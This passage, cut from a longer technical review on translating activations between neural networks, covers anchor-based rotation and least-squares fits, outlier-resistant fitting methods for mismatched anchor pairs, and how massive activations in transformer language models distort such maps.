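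By this count, 300 centred anchors in 768 dimensions leave 109,746 of the rotation's 294,528 numbers undetermined. Yet the rotation starts to lead on CIFAR-100 at 300 anchors, likely because the images' activations vary mostly in far fewer than 768 directions, so errors in the other directions have little effect on the classifier.

According to Li, noise causes an error of order σ√(d/K) in the fitted rotation once K is a large enough multiple of d. Halving the error therefore requires four times as many anchors. Least squares has the same rate when anchors are plentiful, but a rotation has about half as many free parameters, so its excess squared error is about half as large. This advantage shrinks as K grows. If the true map stretches some directions, the rotation has an error that more anchors can't remove, and least squares eventually becomes more accurate.

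### Fitting a rotation without pairs

For some networks, a rotation can be found without anchors. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) scales both sets of vectors to length one and searches for the rotation that makes the two sets overlap most. The overlap score averages a Gaussian function of the angle between every rotated source point and every target point, so it can be computed without knowing which points match. The search runs gradient ascent from 50 random starts and keeps the rotation with the highest score.

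They tested the method on pairs of identical image classifiers and compared it with Procrustes on 1,024 anchors. The stitched networks scored 96.6% without anchors and 96.8% with them on MNIST, 72.8% and 73.5% on CIFAR-10, and 31.2% and 34.5% on CIFAR-100. The search takes about an hour per pair of spaces. The test conditions were favourable because both clouds came from the same 1,024 images and every point had an exact counterpart. They report that the method often still needs anchors for more complex spaces, such as those of CLIP and FastText word embeddings.

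### Inverse relative projection

A third remedy is to remove anchors that are too similar. Maiorca and colleagues do this in inverse relative projection, a method from 2024 that translates through relative vectors instead of fitting a map from source to target. Let the rows of A_X and A_Y be the two networks' anchors, centred and scaled to length one. For a source activation x, centred and scaled in the same way, the relative vector is A_X x. If the two networks differ only by a rotation, the target activation has the same relative vector, so A_Y y = A_X x. Solving for y with the pseudo-inverse gives

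ŷ = A_Y⁺ A_X x

The last step restores the target's typical length and mean. Each side needs only its own anchors, so one can prepare the networks separately and combine them later, without fitting a new map for every pair.

Least squares inverts the source anchors. Inverse relative projection inverts the target anchors instead, so it becomes unstable when they are nearly linearly dependent. It also relies more than least squares does on the networks differing by a rotation. For example, if the target doubles one source direction and, for simplicity, the vectors are not rescaled, least squares finds the factor of 2 given enough anchors. Inverse relative projection gives ½ because it inverts target anchors that are twice as large in that direction.

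Maiorca and colleagues stabilise the inverse as follows.

1. Draw as many random anchors as the source has dimensions.
2. Start a subset and repeatedly add the anchor farthest from those already in it. This is farthest-point sampling, with 1 − |cos θ| as the distance, so two anchors pointing in opposite directions count as duplicates.
3. Stop when every remaining anchor is closer than a threshold δ to some anchor in the subset.
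4. Translate with this subset alone. Repeat with new random seeds to get ω subsets, and average the ω translations.

Averaging recovers some of the information that each subset discards. In the main classification tests, ω was 8 and δ was between 0.65 and 0.75, which kept the anchors at least 70° to 76° apart, depending on δ.

| Dataset | δ | Accuracy after translation | Accuracy with the classifier's own encoder |
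|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100, coarse | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-100, fine | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| TREC | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| N24News (news articles) | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The loss ranges from 0.03 on CIFAR-10 to 0.20 on the fine CIFAR-100 classes. In the 2023 experiments, the loss with direct rotation was only 0.05 on the fine classes, but the two studies used different sets of encoders.

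On coarse CIFAR-100, with 768 anchors, stronger pruning brought translations between encoders closer to the true vectors up to a δ of about 0.8. Averaging over many subsets helped most when pruning was heavy. On TREC, similarity between the translated and true vectors correlated with classification accuracy at 0.7, and the best results came from few anchors with a low condition number. Maiorca and colleagues conclude that a stable inverse matters more than having many anchors.

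The condition number and the number of anchors left after pruning had a correlation of 0.93, which makes their effects hard to separate. An unregularised inverse is also least stable when there are as many anchors as dimensions, which is where the method starts, so removing anchors at random might help too. Comparing pruned subsets with random subsets of the same size would show how much the selection contributes. A ridge-style inverse would be another useful comparison, because it limits the instability without discarding anchors.

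### Choosing which inputs to use

Most of the experiments above draw anchors uniformly at random, and there is little evidence that other choices give better affine maps. The closest comparison comes from *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency* (2026), which links matching items in two collections of embeddings, starting from a few known pairs. The researchers compared choosing these pairs at random, as the nearest neighbours of one random item, and as the items closest to the centres of k-means clusters (groups of nearby points). Across five datasets with Qwen and OpenAI embeddings, the choice changed performance by at most 3.0 percentage points. This result may not carry over to least squares, where a tight cluster of anchors would cover most directions poorly.

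Choosing anchors is also harder when they have to suit several networks, because two inputs can be far apart in one network's space and close together in another's. Inverse relative projection chooses its anchor subsets in the source space, although it inverts a matrix from the target space. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) instead runs farthest-point or k-means selection on each model separately, pools the results and draws the final anchors from the pool at random.

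Another drawback of farthest-point sampling is that it favours unusual inputs, so the selected anchors may not have the same means and standard deviations as ordinary inputs, which matters for maps that use standard scaling. One can avoid this by computing these statistics on the full random sample and using the selected anchors only to compute the matrix. The sample should still resemble the inputs the map will translate, because anchors from another subject area may miss important directions.

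The number of anchors also depends on the purpose. *Relative Geometry of Neural Forecasters* (2026) uses relative vectors to compare a trained forecasting network with the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that produces chaotic motion. Three anchors gave a fairly reliable similarity score, and using different anchors for the network and the system brought the score to about zero. Fitting a linear map probably takes more anchors than computing a single score, because a map between two 768-dimensional spaces has 589,824 entries.

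For a new pair of networks, the safest guide is a curve like Maiorca's, made by fitting the map on growing subsets of the anchors and scoring each fit on the same held-out pairs. If least squares gets worse as K approaches the source's width while ridge keeps improving, the map is poorly estimated, and more anchors or a stronger penalty should help. If both methods level off at a low score even when K is well beyond that width, more anchors of the same kind probably won't help.

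## Wrong pairs and extreme samples among the anchors

The fits so far treat every anchor pair as correct. But a caption may belong to another photograph, a dictionary may give a wrong translation, or a damaged file may produce activations far outside the usual range. Maiorca and colleagues call their closed-form algorithms robust, but their procedure has no step to detect such anchors or limit their effect.

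They do show that the lengths of each encoder's activation vectors cluster around a single mean on N24News, a collection of news articles with photographs. They say this usually suits standard scaling. It is some evidence against extreme samples, but not against wrong pairs, because a photograph and another photograph's caption both have vectors of ordinary length. It also doesn't rule out individual features that are extreme in every sample, which are a separate problem.

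### How much damage one anchor can do

Statisticians describe the damage from bad anchors with two measures. An anchor's influence is how much the estimate changes when that anchor changes. The breakdown point is the smallest share of anchors that, if given arbitrary values, can push the estimate arbitrarily far off.

Moving one anchor by δ moves the mean by δ/K, so a single anchor can shift the mean arbitrarily far. The mean therefore has a breakdown point of 1/K, the lowest possible. The standard deviation has the same breakdown point, and a single very distant value raises it to about δ/√K. With many anchors, only a gross error does harm. Among 1,000 anchors, for example, one value has to lie about 55 standard deviations from the mean to double the standard deviation. The median has a breakdown point of about one half.

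For least squares, adding an error e to one anchor's target adds exᵀ to M and therefore exᵀC_X⁻¹ to the fitted matrix, ignoring the small shift in the mean. The change is proportional to e, so one anchor can again ruin the fit, even with ridge, which reduces the change but doesn't limit how large it can get.

A single anchor can't make a rotation grow without limit, but it can still change which rotation is fitted. If e is large enough, exᵀ dominates M, and the Procrustes solution maps the direction of x to that of e. In two dimensions this fixes the whole map except for a possible reflection, while in 768 dimensions the other anchors still determine what happens to the remaining 767 directions.

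This difference fits what Yehezkel Lubin, Goldberger and Goldberg (2019) found in *Aligning Vector-spaces with Noisy Supervised Lexicons*. They rotated nine random points in a plane and added a tenth pair of unrelated points. Procrustes and an unconstrained linear fit were both exact without the tenth pair, but adding it made both miss all nine correct points, and the unconstrained fit missed by more. The pattern was the same with 5,000 pairs of 300-dimensional word vectors.

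### One bad number in the four-anchor example

In the earlier four-anchor example for standard scaling, the fitted rotation was a quarter turn, and the map correctly sent (1, 1) to (−5, 15). Suppose someone records the fourth target as (995, 5) instead of (15, 5). The mean of the first target feature rises from 5 to 250, and its standard deviation rises from about 7 to 430. The fitted rotation is still exactly a quarter turn, but the map now sends (1, 1) to about (−358, 15). The error comes entirely from undoing the scaling with the corrupted mean and standard deviation.

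Medians fix this case. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median distance from the median. The first target feature now has the values −5, 5, 5 and 995, so its median and MAD are both 5, as they were before the error. Using medians and MADs in both spaces sends (1, 1) back to (−5, 15).

A weakness of the MAD in neural networks is that it is zero for any feature that has the same value on more than half of the anchors, and a ReLU's output may well be zero that often. Medians and MADs are also less precise than means and standard deviations when the data are clean and roughly Gaussian. *Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of loss of precision among the general drawbacks of robust methods, along with extra computation.

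Putting the same error of 980 in the first target makes it (985, 25) instead of (5, 25). This time the error also changes the rotation.

| Procedure | Fitted rotation | Translation of (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Means and standard deviations, ordinary Procrustes | 51° | (−30, 25) |
| Medians and MADs, ordinary Procrustes | 3.5° | (19, 26) |
| Medians and MADs, smallest sum of unsquared distances | 75° | (−7, 20) |
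| First anchor removed, means and standard deviations, ordinary Procrustes | 90° | (−5, 15) |

Using medians and MADs makes the rotation worse here. Under standard scaling no value can exceed √(K − 1), which is 1.73 for four anchors, because an extreme value inflates the standard deviation that divides it. Median scaling leaves the bad value at 97.5, so it dominates M. Switching to medians therefore also requires a fit that resists extreme anchors.

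Median scaling makes the bad anchor easy to find. After the 3.5° fit, its residual (the distance between translated and recorded target) is 95.5 in scaled units, and no other anchor has a residual above 2.5. After the 51° fit, the bad anchor's residual is only 0.90, smaller than those of two correct anchors (1.02 and 1.88). A bad anchor can pull the fit so close to itself that its residual looks normal, an effect known as masking.

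The third row doesn't reach 90° because one bad anchor in four is enough to move the median of the first target feature from 5 to 10 and double its MAD.

### Wrong pairs of ordinary vectors

A mismatched caption usually does less damage. Suppose the target is an exact linear function Tx of the source, but a share ε of the anchors have targets drawn at random from other inputs. The products of unrelated vectors average to zero, so with very many anchors M shrinks to 1 − ε times its correct value. Least squares then gives (1 − ε)T, and its R² on new inputs is 1 − ε². With 10% wrong pairs, R² is still 0.99. The Procrustes rotation doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on the scale of M.

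With fewer anchors, the mismatches act like noise with a variance of about 2ε times the target's. Putting this variance into the formula of Belkin and colleagues from the previous section gives a rough estimate of the loss in accuracy in 768 dimensions. Eight wrong pairs among 800 lower the R² of least squares by about 0.5, while thirty among 3,000 lower it by less than 0.01. So for random mismatches, collecting more anchors may help more than any special fitting method.

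Systematic mismatches don't average out. If a faulty script gives every photograph of a dog the caption of some cat, M contains a consistent relation between dog photographs and cat captions, and more anchors from the same script reinforce it. The methods below may detect the mismatched pairs if they are a minority, but if most anchors share the same error, the correct pairs will look like the outliers.

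### Trimming by residual

The outlier-resistant methods below (trimming, reweighting and consensus) have no single closed-form solution. They repeat the closed-form fit many times with different anchors or weights.

Trimming works as follows.

1. Fit the map on all anchors.
2. Compute every anchor's residual, ‖yᵢ − ŷᵢ‖.
3. Set aside a fixed share of anchors with the largest residuals, say 10%.
4. Recompute the means, scales and map on the rest.
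5. Return to step 2, with all anchors eligible again, until the set of kept anchors stops changing.

*Sinkhorn-CPD* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Trimmed ICP, a method for aligning three-dimensional scans, uses the same idea. Step 1 is the weak point. In the example above, trimming the largest residual after the 51° fit would discard a correct anchor, the fourth, and keep the bad one. Starting from median-scaled data or from several random subsets makes this less likely.

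Trimming an unconstrained linear map also requires many more anchors than dimensions. If an anchor's target contains an error, the fit reproduces a fraction h = xᵀC_X⁻¹x of it, called the anchor's leverage, and only the remaining 1 − h appears in the residual. With K anchors in d dimensions, h averages about d/K. When K is close to d, least squares therefore fits right and wrong pairs almost exactly, and the residuals can't be used to tell them apart.

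Yehezkel Lubin and colleagues estimate from the data how many pairs to drop. They assume that correct targets scatter around Qx with variance σ², where Q is the rotation, and that wrong targets scatter around their own mean with a larger variance. The algorithm first fits Q by Procrustes on all pairs. It then labels each pair as correct or wrong, whichever is more probable, refits Q on the pairs labeled correct, updates the variances and the share of correct pairs, and repeats until that share converges. On simulated data with wrong pairs, it recovered the map perfectly.

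### Huber weights

Reweighting lowers the weight of suspicious anchors instead of discarding them. According to Wang and colleagues, robust estimation began formally with Peter Huber in the 1960s, but efficient algorithms for high-dimensional problems appeared only around 2016. Huber's loss treats a residual r as ordinary least squares does up to a cutoff c and grows only in proportion to r beyond it:

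loss(r) = r²/2 if r ≤ c, and cr − c²/2 if r > c

One can minimise it by giving each anchor the weight wᵢ = min(1, c/rᵢ), solving a weighted least-squares problem, recomputing the residuals and weights, and repeating. Each weighted problem has the same closed form as before. With means x̄ and ȳ that use the weights, the sums become

M = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ and C_X = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ

A common choice is to set the cutoff c to a multiple of the median residual, so that it scales with the units of the target.

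Huber weights limit the effect of a wrong target, but not of an extreme source vector. An anchor's influence on the map is its weighted residual times the length of its source vector x, and the weights cap only the weighted residual, at c. A source vector a thousand times longer than the rest can therefore still dominate the fit. Scaling every centred source vector to unit length removes this problem but discards the length information discussed earlier.

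### Procrustes on unsquared distances

Setting c close to zero leads to a method with stronger theory, which minimises the sum of plain distances, Σ‖yᵢ − Rxᵢ‖. The weights become wᵢ = 1/rᵢ, with a small floor on rᵢ to avoid dividing by zero. Each weighted fit can only lower the sum or leave it unchanged. For any current residual r₀, a new residual r satisfies

r ≤ (r²/r₀ + r₀)/2

with equality at r = r₀. The weighted fit minimises the total of the right-hand sides, so the total of the left-hand sides can't go up.

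Orozco Bohorquez, Khoo and Ying (2020) analysed this problem in *Maximizing robustness of point-set registration by leveraging non-convexity*. In their model, the source points lie at random on a sphere, the correct pairs differ by an exact rotation, and the wrong pairs have random targets. They prove that, for any share of wrong pairs below 100%, minimising the sum of distances over rotations recovers the exact rotation from almost any starting rotation if there are enough points. In a simulation with 1,024 pairs in six dimensions, this method recovered the exact rotation with up to 95% wrong pairs, while ordinary Procrustes was off by more than 0.01 with only 10%.

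This works only if the search is restricted to rotations. Minimising the same sum over all matrices is an easier, convex problem, but it finds the rotation only if fewer than about 59% of pairs are wrong in high dimensions, or 60% in three dimensions. No other convex version of the problem works above that limit.

In the theorem for rotations, "enough points" means a number of pairs that grows like d⁴, which is about 350 billion for 768 dimensions, before any constants. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so reweighting may work with far fewer pairs, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will work with the few thousand anchors people use.

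No map between two real networks is exact, so assuming that correct pairs match exactly is also a problem. Jasa, Bergmann and colleagues (2025), in *Procrustes Problems on Random Matrices*, show what can happen when every pair has some error. They rotated ten points in a plane, displaced some or all of them, and tried to recover the angle in three ways: ordinary Procrustes, a version using unsquared distances, and a "spectral" version that minimises the largest singular value of the error matrix. The table gives the error in radians (0.79 is about 45°), with 0.00 meaning an error below one ten-millionth.

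| Displacement | Ordinary | Spectral | Unsquared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two points, equally far, at right angles | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two points, unequally far, at right angles | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Two points, unequally far, at another angle | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| All points, along one direction | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| All points, half as far, plus random noise | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.56 |

Unsquared distances work best when a few points are badly wrong and worst when all the points have moved. The fourth row makes the ordinary fit look better than it should, because the researchers chose displacements that cancel exactly in M. The fifth row is a fairer comparison, and unsquared distances still do clearly worse there, though ten points in two dimensions are limited evidence for general advice. Translation between networks falls between these cases, because every pair has some diffuse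 error and a few perhaps have gross errors. Huber weights with a moderate cutoff are a reasonable compromise, since they treat the diffuse errors as least squares does.

Jasa and colleagues solved the spectral and unsquared problems with a direct search that tries many small rotations and keeps those that help. This is practical in a few dimensions, but a rotation in 768 dimensions has far too many free parameters. They also report that the closed-form rotation could often replace the exact solution when testing whether two random graphs have the same underlying structure.

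Peng, Lin and Stevenson (2021), in *Cross-Lingual Word Embedding Refinement by ℓ1 Norm Optimisation*, minimise another unsquared quantity, the sum of the absolute errors of all coordinates. This limits the effect of single bad coordinates as well as bad pairs, but the result depends on the target's coordinate axes. They follow the gradient downhill in tiny steps that keep the matrix orthogonal, so even the individual steps are not closed-form fits. The calculation took three hours on average and up to twelve, compared with less than a second for the singular value decomposition.

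### Random-sample consensus

Random-sample consensus, or RANSAC, avoids starting from a contaminated fit. It randomly draws just enough anchors to determine a map, fits the map to those alone, and counts how many of the other anchors have a residual below a threshold. After many draws, it takes the map with the highest count and refits it on all the anchors whose residuals are below the threshold. Orozco Bohorquez and colleagues describe RANSAC as the most common algorithm in computer vision for finding the largest set of consistent points.

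At least one draw must contain no wrong pairs, and this gets much harder as the dimension grows. Fitting a rotation in 768 dimensions requires a sample of about 768 anchors. If 1% of pairs are wrong, a sample that size is clean with probability 0.99⁷⁶⁸, or about 0.04%, and it takes about 10,400 draws to have a 99% chance of getting a clean one. If 5% are wrong, it takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ draws. Reducing both spaces to 50 principal components first lowers the 5% figure to 58 draws, but contaminated anchors can distort those components.

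*Spectral Embeddings Leak Graph Topology* (Nguyen-Cong, Hy and Dinh, 2026) uses RANSAC with Procrustes to join overlapping fragments of a graph. It describes each node by a limited number of coordinates, which keeps the computation manageable.

### Finding the good pairs before fitting

It is also possible to look for wrong pairs without fitting a map at all. Wu, Khoo and Wang (2026), in *Inlier Recovery for Robust Registration via Gram-Matrix Overlap*, use the fact that rotations preserve dot products. If pairs i and j are both correct, the dot product of their source vectors equals that of their target vectors, so multiplying the two gives a square, which can't be negative. If either pair is wrong, the product is as likely to be negative as positive. After centring all vectors and scaling them to unit length, they compute for each pair

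Sᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ)(yᵢ·yⱼ)

and split the pairs into a group with high sums and a group with low sums. An ordinary closed-form fit on the high group completes the procedure. The two spaces can even have different dimensions, since each dot product uses only one of them.

When there are about as many dimensions as pairs, the sums separate correct pairs from wrong ones perfectly with high probability, even if the number of correct pairs is only of the order of √K, apart from logarithmic factors. But the proof assumes that the features are independent and Gaussian and that correct pairs match exactly. Activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so two unrelated pairs can agree by chance more often than they would under these assumptions. In a test on 12,000 points of a brain scan with six features each, where a fifth of the pairs were wrong, the method mislabelled 7.2%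 of the pairs, compared with 20% if every pair were labelled correct.

*A Survey Of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Models* (2017) describes a simpler filter from work on bilingual dictionaries. Vulić and Korhonen's method fits a first map, collects word pairs whose vectors are each other's nearest neighbours in the shared space, and fits a second map on those pairs. Applied to anchors, this would remove many wrong pairs, but also correct pairs that the first map translates badly. The residuals on the remaining anchors would therefore understate the translation error.

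### Tests on dictionaries and on network activations

Bilingual dictionaries provide most of the evidence from real data. Yehezkel Lubin and colleagues replaced Procrustes with their noise-aware version in a system that builds its own dictionary step by step. Averaged over ten runs, the share of English words translated correctly rose from 48.1% to 48.2% into Italian, from 48.2% to 48.9% into German, from 32.6% to 33.7% into Finnish and from 37.3% to 37.8% into Spanish. They consider these gains a lower bound because the test dictionaries contain similar mistakes.

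In the English–Italian dictionary, 12.1% of the pairs were potentially misleading, such as "dog" translated as "dog", and filtering reduced that to 4.6%. The gains were still small, probably because the rotation was already nearly right, as the calculation for random mismatches would suggest. *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax* (2017) supports this explanation, since its English–Italian rotation reached high precision with a dictionary made only of strings that appear in both languages.

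Gains may be larger when more of the pairs are wrong. In the same study, Yehezkel Lubin and colleagues aligned English word vectors from the 1900s with vectors from the 1990s by pairing each word with itself, which is wrong for words whose meaning has changed. The algorithm marked 45.5% of the pairs as noise. With ordinary Procrustes, the nearest 1900s word to the modern "car" was "cab", and the nearest to "driver" was "stepped". With the noise-aware fit, the nearest word to each was the word itself. These are selected examples, and the study reports no overall accuracy for this task.

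Peng and colleagues report larger benefits. Across ten languages, their method beat four strong baselines at translating words and at transferring a language-inference classifier between languages. They kept only mutual translations before fitting, so the gains may come more from handling large errors in correct pairs than from handling wrong pairs.

Few tests appear to have used neural network activations. In the fact-checking study described earlier, a rotation fitted entirely on wrongly paired claims did much worse than no map. This shows that correct pairing matters, but not how many wrong pairs a fit can tolerate.

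Methods that don't use individual pairs avoid the problem of wrong pairs. The search by Narayanaswamy and colleagues compares only the overall shapes of the two clouds of activations, and Maiorca describes a variant of stitching that needs only a dataset's class labels.

For fits that do use pairs, the missing experiment is easy to run. It consists of shuffling the targets of 1%, 5% and 20% of the anchors, keeping the test pairs clean, and comparing ordinary and reweighted versions of each map at several values of K. If the calculation above carries over to real activations, wrong pairs should degrade the least-squares map most when K is close to the source's dimension, and should hardly change the rotation until they make up a large share of the anchors.

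## Coordinates with extreme values in transformers

A few coordinates can dominate the fit even when every anchor pair is correct. This is common in transformers, the type of network used in current language models and many image encoders. A transformer keeps one activation vector for each input token, and each layer adds its output to that vector. In some models, a few coordinates of these vectors are thousands of times larger than the rest.

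### Massive activations and outlier features

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. In the language model LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 activations at a middle layer, and at most four are massive. They always occur in the same two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest has a magnitude of about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. In LLaMA2-13B, massive activations occur only at the first token. In Mixtral-8x7B, they reach 7,100 and also occur at words such as "and" and "of".

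Outlier features are coordinates that are large at many tokens. The same researchers used an older definition, with a threshold of 6, and found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of these coordinates had massive activations.

Centering removes a coordinate's large mean but leaves a large spread unchanged, so it also matters which of the two a coordinate has. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found a coordinate in the last layer of the language model XLNet with a mean of 180, while the other coordinates averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

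### Where massive activations come from

Massive activations usually appear suddenly. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace them to the feed-forward part of one or two early layers, which multiplies two linear projections of a token's vector together. If h is the token's normalised vector, the output in an affected coordinate is roughly

λ(s·h)²

where s is a fixed direction and λ is very large. A token whose vector lines up with s gets an enormous value. All the affected coordinates have nearly the same s, so they become extreme together and in nearly fixed proportions. Later layers only add to the vector, so the extreme values persist until a layer near the end adds almost exactly their opposite. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, they appear at layer 7 and disappear in the last two.

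Two other papers support this account. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations emerge within one layer and then keep a stable direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that a single channel in the input to the feed-forward part controls whether massive activations appear, and that the channel's position is fixed for each model.

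Someone translating activations can therefore avoid most of the problem by choosing a layer outside this range, if the application allows it. Future models may also lack massive activations, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed them during training without making the model worse at predicting text.

### How large they are in current models

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) recorded activations at selected words in ordinary sentences. The largest values were about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. In models with values this large in the middle layers, one or two principal components explained 50% to 90% of the variance there. Models without such values needed hundreds of components.

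Sun, Canziani and colleagues found massive activations in Llama-3-8B, despite its low figure here. The difference probably comes from which tokens each study recorded. Input to Llama models normally starts with a special beginning-of-sequence token, which has the massive values. Qwen2.5 doesn't add one by default, so the first word may have them instead. Li and Subramani didn't test this explanation. OLMo-2-7B does seem to have no massive activations, since Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues found none in it (*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, 2025).

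In the last layer, variance is moderately concentrated in a few coordinates. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*. On average, the coordinate with the most variance held about 9% of the total (1% to 17% depending on the model), and the top five held about 19% (4% to 31%).

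Variance is probably much more concentrated in the middle layers. In all eight models, the researchers' measure of how evenly variance is spread fell to its lower bound there, the value it takes when one direction holds all the variance. They attribute this to the models compressing information into abstract signals, but massive activations at the first token would have the same effect.

A rough calculation for LLaMA2-7B shows how strong that effect can be. Its two massive coordinates average 2,557 and −1,507 at the first token. If the anchors are all the tokens of many 100-token texts, 1% of them are first tokens. If the model's 4,096 features otherwise have a standard deviation of about 0.5, the difference between first tokens and other tokens accounts for about 99% of the total variance, so a map that captured only whether a token came first would have a pooled R² of about 0.99.

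### A three-feature example

Outlier features cause trouble even without special tokens. Suppose a source has three centred, uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the target's features are

y₁ = 0.8x₁ + 6x₂

y₂ = x₂

y₃ = noise with a standard deviation of 0.1

The noise is unrelated to the source, but on the anchors it happens to correlate at 0.3 with x₂. The table gives R² on new inputs for each target feature. If a fit leaves out a feature, the map returns that feature's mean.

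| Fit | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, unscaled | 0.61 | 0.45 | −1.14 |
| Rotation, standard scaling | 0.89 | 0.82 | −1.00 |
| Rotation, standard scaling, without x₃ and y₃ | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Rotation, unscaled, without x₁ and y₁ | 0 | 1.00 | −1.09 |
| Least squares, scaled or not | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.09 |

Without scaling, y₁ makes up 99% of the target's variance, so it almost entirely determines the squared error. The best rotation turns x₁ and x₂ by about 4°, because this fits y₁ slightly better and lowers the total squared error from 40.0 to 39.6. Leaving them unrotated would reproduce y₂ perfectly, but the turn mixes 7% of x₁ into the prediction of y₂. Because x₁ varies so much, this adds an error of about 0.74 to a feature whose standard deviation is only 1.

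Standard scaling gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ equal weight. Both y₁ and y₂ improve a lot, but y₃ is pure noise, and the rotation fits its chance correlation, which lowers the R² of y₂ from 0.90 to 0.82. With 1,000 anchors, a typical chance correlation is only about 0.03, but ninety noise features could together tilt the rotation about as much as y₃ does here.

Least squares recovers y₁ and y₂ exactly because it fits each target feature separately. Ridge would still depend on how the source features are scaled.

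### Why unrelated vectors look alike

Centering keeps a large shared component from inflating cosine similarity. In a transformer, that component can be a single coordinate. For example, the vectors (30, 1, 0) and (30, −1, 0) have a similarity of 0.998, which becomes −1 after subtracting a mean of 30 from the first coordinate.

Centering doesn't help if the first coordinate has a mean of zero and a large spread. The vector (10, 1, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with (10, −1, 0) and −0.98 with (−10, 1, 0), so the result depends almost entirely on the sign of the first coordinate.

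Timkey and van Schijndel found that randomly chosen tokens in XLNet's layer 11 had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, and that one coordinate contributed more than 99% of it. They also removed the three coordinates that contributed most in each model and checked how well the remaining similarities predicted the original ones. In GPT-2's last layer, the remaining similarities explained only 23% of the variance in the original ones, compared with 99% in Word2Vec, which isn't a transformer. Standardising the coordinates brought cosine similarity closer to human judgments of word similarity.

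A translation score based on raw cosine similarity can therefore be high even if the map gets only one coordinate right. Timkey and van Schijndel also found that the dominant coordinates correlate strongly with a token's position and with punctuation. Two language models can easily share these correlations even if their activations have nothing else in common.

### What first tokens do to standard scaling

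Standard scaling works well for a coordinate that varies widely across all tokens, but much less well for one that is extreme at only a few. Suppose one of 1,000 anchors is a first token with a value of 2,557 in some coordinate, and the other 999 have values near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The coordinate's overall standard deviation is then about 81. After scaling, the standard deviation among the ordinary anchors is only about 0.006, so the coordinate barely distinguishes them.

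On the target side, the procedure magnifies errors when it undoes the scaling. An error of 0.1 in the scaled coordinate becomes an error of 8 in the target's own units, which is 16 times the coordinate's normal spread.

Averaging over tokens, a common way to get one vector per text, doesn't remove extreme values if the average includes the first token. A value of 2,557 at the first token contributes 128 to the average of a 20-token text but 13 to that of a 200-token text, so the coordinate mostly measures text length. Two networks with massive activations will agree on this coordinate after a simple map, but the agreement has nothing to do with what the text means.

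Extreme values can also corrupt the anchors before fitting begins. Owen and colleagues report that activations in Gemma-3 exceed the largest number float16 can hold, about 65,500, and become infinite. They used 32-bit numbers for these models instead.

### Comparing the treatments

| Treatment | Coordinate with a large spread at every token | Coordinate extreme at a few tokens | Is the map still affine? |
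|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scaling | Gives it the same weight as the rest | Squeezes the ordinary tokens together | Yes |
| Clipping each feature at its 95th percentile | Trims only the tails | Removes the extremes if they affect under 5% of anchors | No |
| Capping at three standard deviations | Changes little | Reduces the extremes but may leave them large | No |
| Dropping the coordinate | Removes it and its content | Removes it and its content | Yes |
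| Excluding the tokens | Changes nothing | Removes the extremes | Yes, for the remaining tokens |

Clipping replaces every value beyond a limit with the limit itself. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* provides the clearest evidence that clipping affects how similar models appear. Murphy and Brostow compared language models from different families using centred kernel alignment, which is 1 when two models' tables of similarities between inputs are proportional and averages 0 when they are unrelated. In late layers, the alignment of activations was 0.76 without clipping and 0.88 when they were clipped at the 95th percentile. Extreme values had evidently hidden some of the agreement, but a higher alignment score doesn't guarantee that a fitted map will be more accurate. Clipping the target's anchors also teaches the map to produce clipped values, which the decoder may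 not handle well.

Capping at three standard deviations works poorly when only a few tokens are extreme, because those tokens inflate the standard deviation used to set the cap. In the example with 1,000 anchors, the cap would be about 245, and the coordinate's standard deviation after capping would still be about 8, or 16 times its normal value. Repeating the capping or basing the cap on the median absolute deviation would work better. Chakraborty and colleagues ranked the eight models by how many dimensions each uses, and the rankings didn't change when they capped the five coordinates with the most variance at three standard deviations. This shows that outliers didn't determine those rankings, but it doesn't test translation.

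The most direct way to handle massive activations is to exclude the tokens where they occur. This loses little information because the values hardly depend on the input. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest one averages −1,278 with a standard deviation of 15. Excluding the first token isn't always enough, since LLaMA2-7B also has massive activations at the first full stop. *House of Cards* (2024) shows that in Mistral-7B they appear at the first full stop and not at the first word, or at the beginning-of-sequence token if there is one.

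Choosing tokens by the length of their vectors is safer. For video models, Murphy and Brostow excluded positions whose vectors were more than four times the median length. In LLaMA2-7B, the two massive coordinates alone make the first token's vector about 90 times as long as an ordinary one, so the same rule would exclude it.

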